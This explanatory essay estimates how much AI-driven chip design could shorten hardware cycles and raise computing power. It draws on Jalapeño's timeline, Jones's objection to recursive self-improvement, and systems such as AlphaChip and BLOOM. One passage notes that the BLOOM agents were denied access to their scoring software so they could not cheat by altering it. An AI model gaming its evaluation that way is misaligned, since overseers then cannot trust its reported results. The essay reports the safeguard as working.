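A redesign brings no gain until a factory has made the chips. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) estimates that bringing a new leading-edge chip to market costs well over $400 million and takes 18 to 36 months, even with hundreds of engineers.

Engineers first choose the architecture, meaning the main parts of the chip and how they work together. They then write code that describes what every circuit does at each clock tick, and test it in simulation. Software converts the code into logic gates, places them on the chip and routes the wires between them. If a signal arrives too late for the next tick, the engineers must change the code and repeat the later steps. Krishna and colleagues note that testing often takes more than half the budget, because mistakes are so expensive once the design has gone to the factory. This handover,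 called tape-out, can cost tens of millions of dollars each time because the factory needs a new set of photomasks.

Most chips need more than one attempt. WFTV's *AI agents take on coordination work in chip development* cites a 2026 industry survey in which 5 percent of respondents said their first manufactured version was good enough for production, down from 14.4 percent in 2024.

Making chips in large numbers adds more delay. If existing factories are full, someone has to build a new one. *GATE* cites a study of 635 projects in which this took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. Even then, the new design improves only the chips that use it, so if a company replaces 30 percent of its chips in a year with ones that are twice as fast, its total computing power rises by 30 percent.

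OpenAI's Jalapeño chip shows how these stages add up. OpenAI advertises nine months from initial design to tape-out, but it counts from the first circuit code. Tom's Hardware gives 1.5 to 2 years as typical for an ASIC. Shan and colleagues date the first hiring to mid-2024, the tape-out to November 2025 and most of the production to the end of 2027. OpenAI planned to start using the chips by the end of 2026. The last column of the table assumes that AI had reduced the nine months to one.

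| Stage | Jalapeño (months) | With one month of detailed design |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and architecture | 7 | 7 |
| First circuit code to tape-out | 9 | 1 |
| Manufacturing, testing and first use | 13 | 13 |
| First use to large-scale production | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 41 | 33 |

Making detailed design nine times as fast would shorten the whole project by only a fifth, because the other stages would take as long as before (Amdahl's law).

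### Jones's objection to a runaway cycle

In 1999 Yudkowsky described a future in which AIs design faster chips, run faster on them, and so design the next chips in half the time. If the first doubling of speed took 18 months, the next would take 9, the one after that 4.5, and infinitely many doublings would fit into three years.

Doug Jones (1999), in *Re: Singularity in 18 months?*, objected that this ignored the time needed to manufacture chips. Jones, who worked at a rocket company, accepted that an AI could improve its own software and might be a brilliant chip designer. But he argued that the programs that turn a design into a layout would run no faster for an AI than for a person with good tools, and that even a prototype wafer took several weeks to pass through a factory. He concluded that computing speed would double at most about once a month. An AI could try to automate the factory,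 but that would probably mean building a new one, with human workers slowing the process.

Jones's limit still allows very fast progress. At one doubling a month, a thousandfold gain takes ten months. Jalapeño suggests a longer cycle. Shan and colleagues write that by August 2026 the team had worked with physical chips for only three months, which implies a wait of about six months after tape-out. OpenAI's timeline shows its software running on the chip in early 2026, so the wait may have been shorter. If no doubling could take less than six months, and the first two took 18 and 9 months, the other eight would take six months each, and the thousandfold gain would take 75 months.

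There are several possible replies to Jones. An AI can improve software without waiting for a factory, and better software immediately speeds up every existing chip. It can also load new circuits onto FPGAs within a day, although their switchable wiring eliminates much of the gain. Designers can work on several generations at once. OpenAI's second chip was far into development before its first went into use. A factory could then deliver a new design every month even if each took six months to make, but designers would have to start each one before testing its recent predecessors. Good simulation reduces this problem. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI's simulator predicts Jalapeño's speed to within 5 percent.

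These replies weaken Jones's limit on the time per cycle, but they don't show that each cycle would double efficiency. The efficiency of ordinary chips can double at most about seven more times at equal precision before it reaches the estimated ceiling of 118 times the B200's. After that, faster redesign would bring no further gains unless the AI also invented a new kind of device.

### Shorter design time as the real prize

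In another online discussion in 2021, people considered what would happen if AI automated chip design. One of them, who had worked on hardware-design tools, expected custom chips to speed up new kinds of AI program by 10 to 1,000 times and existing ones by 2 to 50 times, although moving data might limit the gain.

A sceptic replied that the moves from CPUs to GPUs and then to TPUs had both increased the share of transistors that do useful work. That share can't exceed 100 percent, and the sceptic thought less than a tenfold gain remained. The first participant mostly agreed. They put TPUs within about a factor of four of the practical optimum, and thought the rest of a possible tenfold gain would require chips built for a particular model.

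They also estimated that AI had already gained a factor of 100 to 400 over simple CPU programs. The figure seems to come from multiplying 1.5 for better software, 5 to 10 for GPUs and 15 to 30 for TPUs. But the TPU factor was relative to Google's earlier mix of CPUs and GPUs. The more of that mix was CPUs, the more the product double-counts the gain from GPUs. If it were all CPUs, the total would be only 22 to 45.

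The participants eventually agreed that the main benefit would be faster chip design. If a research group invents a successor to today's language models, it currently has to run the new method on chips built for something else until a specialised chip is ready. Suppose the specialised chip is ten times as fast as the old chips and the new method stays in use for three years. With a two-year wait, the average speed over the three years is (2 × 1 + 1 × 10) / 3 = 4 times that of the old chips. With a three-month wait, it is 9.25 times. The shorter wait more than doubles the average speed with the same specialised chip. The benefit is much smaller for matrix multiplication, which current chips already do well.

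### What AI contributes to chip design now

AI can save design time or produce a more efficient chip, and many announcements don't separate the two. Google's AlphaChip, the best-known and most disputed example, learns by trial and error where to place large blocks of circuits on a chip. Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* reports that Google used it for three generations of TPUs and described the layouts as "superhuman".

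Critics, including the chip-design researcher Igor Markov, argued that older optimisation methods did at least as well and that outsiders could not reproduce Google's results. Google answered that the main attempt to reproduce them had skipped the system's training on earlier layouts and used much less computing power. Whoever is right, AlphaChip has little effect on a long-range projection because, as Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* points out, it arranges blocks that people have already designed. Synopsys, which sells a different optimisation tool, reports that it has cut chips' power by up to 25 percent, which makes them at most 1.33 times as efficient.

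AlphaEvolve, another Google system, changes the circuits themselves. It uses language models to rewrite a program, scores the results and builds on the best ones. In 2025 it removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. The change was correct, but Google's ordinary design software had also found it. Researchers at Berkeley later used a system based on AlphaEvolve to decide which data a processor should keep in its fast memory. In two days it beat the best existing method by 5.3 percent on one set of programs. On an older set that researchers had studied for years, it took 18 days to gain 0.9 percent.

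Jalapeño is the strongest case with a working chip. AI improved one of its multipliers by 56 percent over the human version, but the complete matrix units became only 10 percent smaller. Most of the chip's advantage over older GPUs must therefore come from other sources, such as newer memory and the human-designed architecture. Broadcom, OpenAI's partner, reuses circuits from earlier chips, which may partly explain the short design time.

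In 2026 AI agents also began to design whole processors. Krishna and colleagues gave their agent, Design Conductor, a 219-word description of a simple CPU. In twelve hours, it produced a complete layout that it had tested against a reference simulator. The CPU is about as fast as a cheap laptop processor from 2011, so the agent saved a great deal of time but did not advance performance. According to *CHIA* (2026), a second version of the agent built an accelerator for AI inference in 80 hours.

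*From Seed to BLOOM* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents can also improve a design. The agents started with BOOM, an open-source CPU that Berkeley researchers had developed for more than a decade. Some agents each studied a part of the processor and proposed a change, while others wrote the circuit code, corrected errors and shortened the slowest paths. The agents had no access to the software that scored their work, so they couldn't cheat by changing it. In less than a month, the system raised the number of instructions per clock tick by 85 percent and the clock speed by 27 percent, which together make the processor about 2.3 times as fast (1.85 × 1.27).

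The new version takes up 33 percent more silicon, so its speed per unit of area rose by a factor of about 1.8. Cui and colleagues also spent many months developing the system before the final run. BOOM was a favourable starting point because a small university team can't add all the refinements that large companies have built into their processors over decades. NVIDIA's matrix units probably offer much less room for improvement.

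| Project | Time for the AI's part | Change in the chip | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley memory policy | 2 days | 5.3% more instructions per tick | Simulation |
| Jalapeño | Part of nine months | Matrix units 10% smaller | Working chip |
| Design Conductor | 12 hours | About equal to a 2011 laptop CPU | Layout |
| BLOOM | Under a month | 2.3 times as fast, 33% larger | Circuit running on FPGAs |
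| Redwood | Under two weeks | 3.4 times the work per watt of a small NVIDIA computer | Projection from an FPGA version |

Agents built Architect Labs' AI accelerator, Redwood, from a specification by two human architects. People still set the direction in most such projects. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a person chose the goals, suggested the main ideas, approved the work and decided when to stop, while agents did the detailed design and testing. Companies that sell design agents report larger time savings, but these figures come from the sellers or their customers and use different baselines, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026).

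### Putting dates on the worked example

A project that began in December 2026 and followed Jalapeño's calendar would reach large-scale production in May 2030. If detailed design took one month instead of nine, it would do so in September 2029. If the owner then replaced 30 percent of its chips in the first year, keeping total electrical power the same, the illustrative gain of 1.8 to 4.8 times would raise its overall computing power to 1.2 to 2.1 times what it had before.

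Multiplying the gain from redesign by the recent trend in AI chips, one doubling every 2.7 years at equal precision, would count some improvements twice, because that trend already includes better designs as well as better transistors. Over 41 months the trend alone gives a factor of 2.4, which is within the range from the worked example. Anyone forecasting a gain well above that range should identify the overhead that the new design removes and explain why earlier designers left it in.
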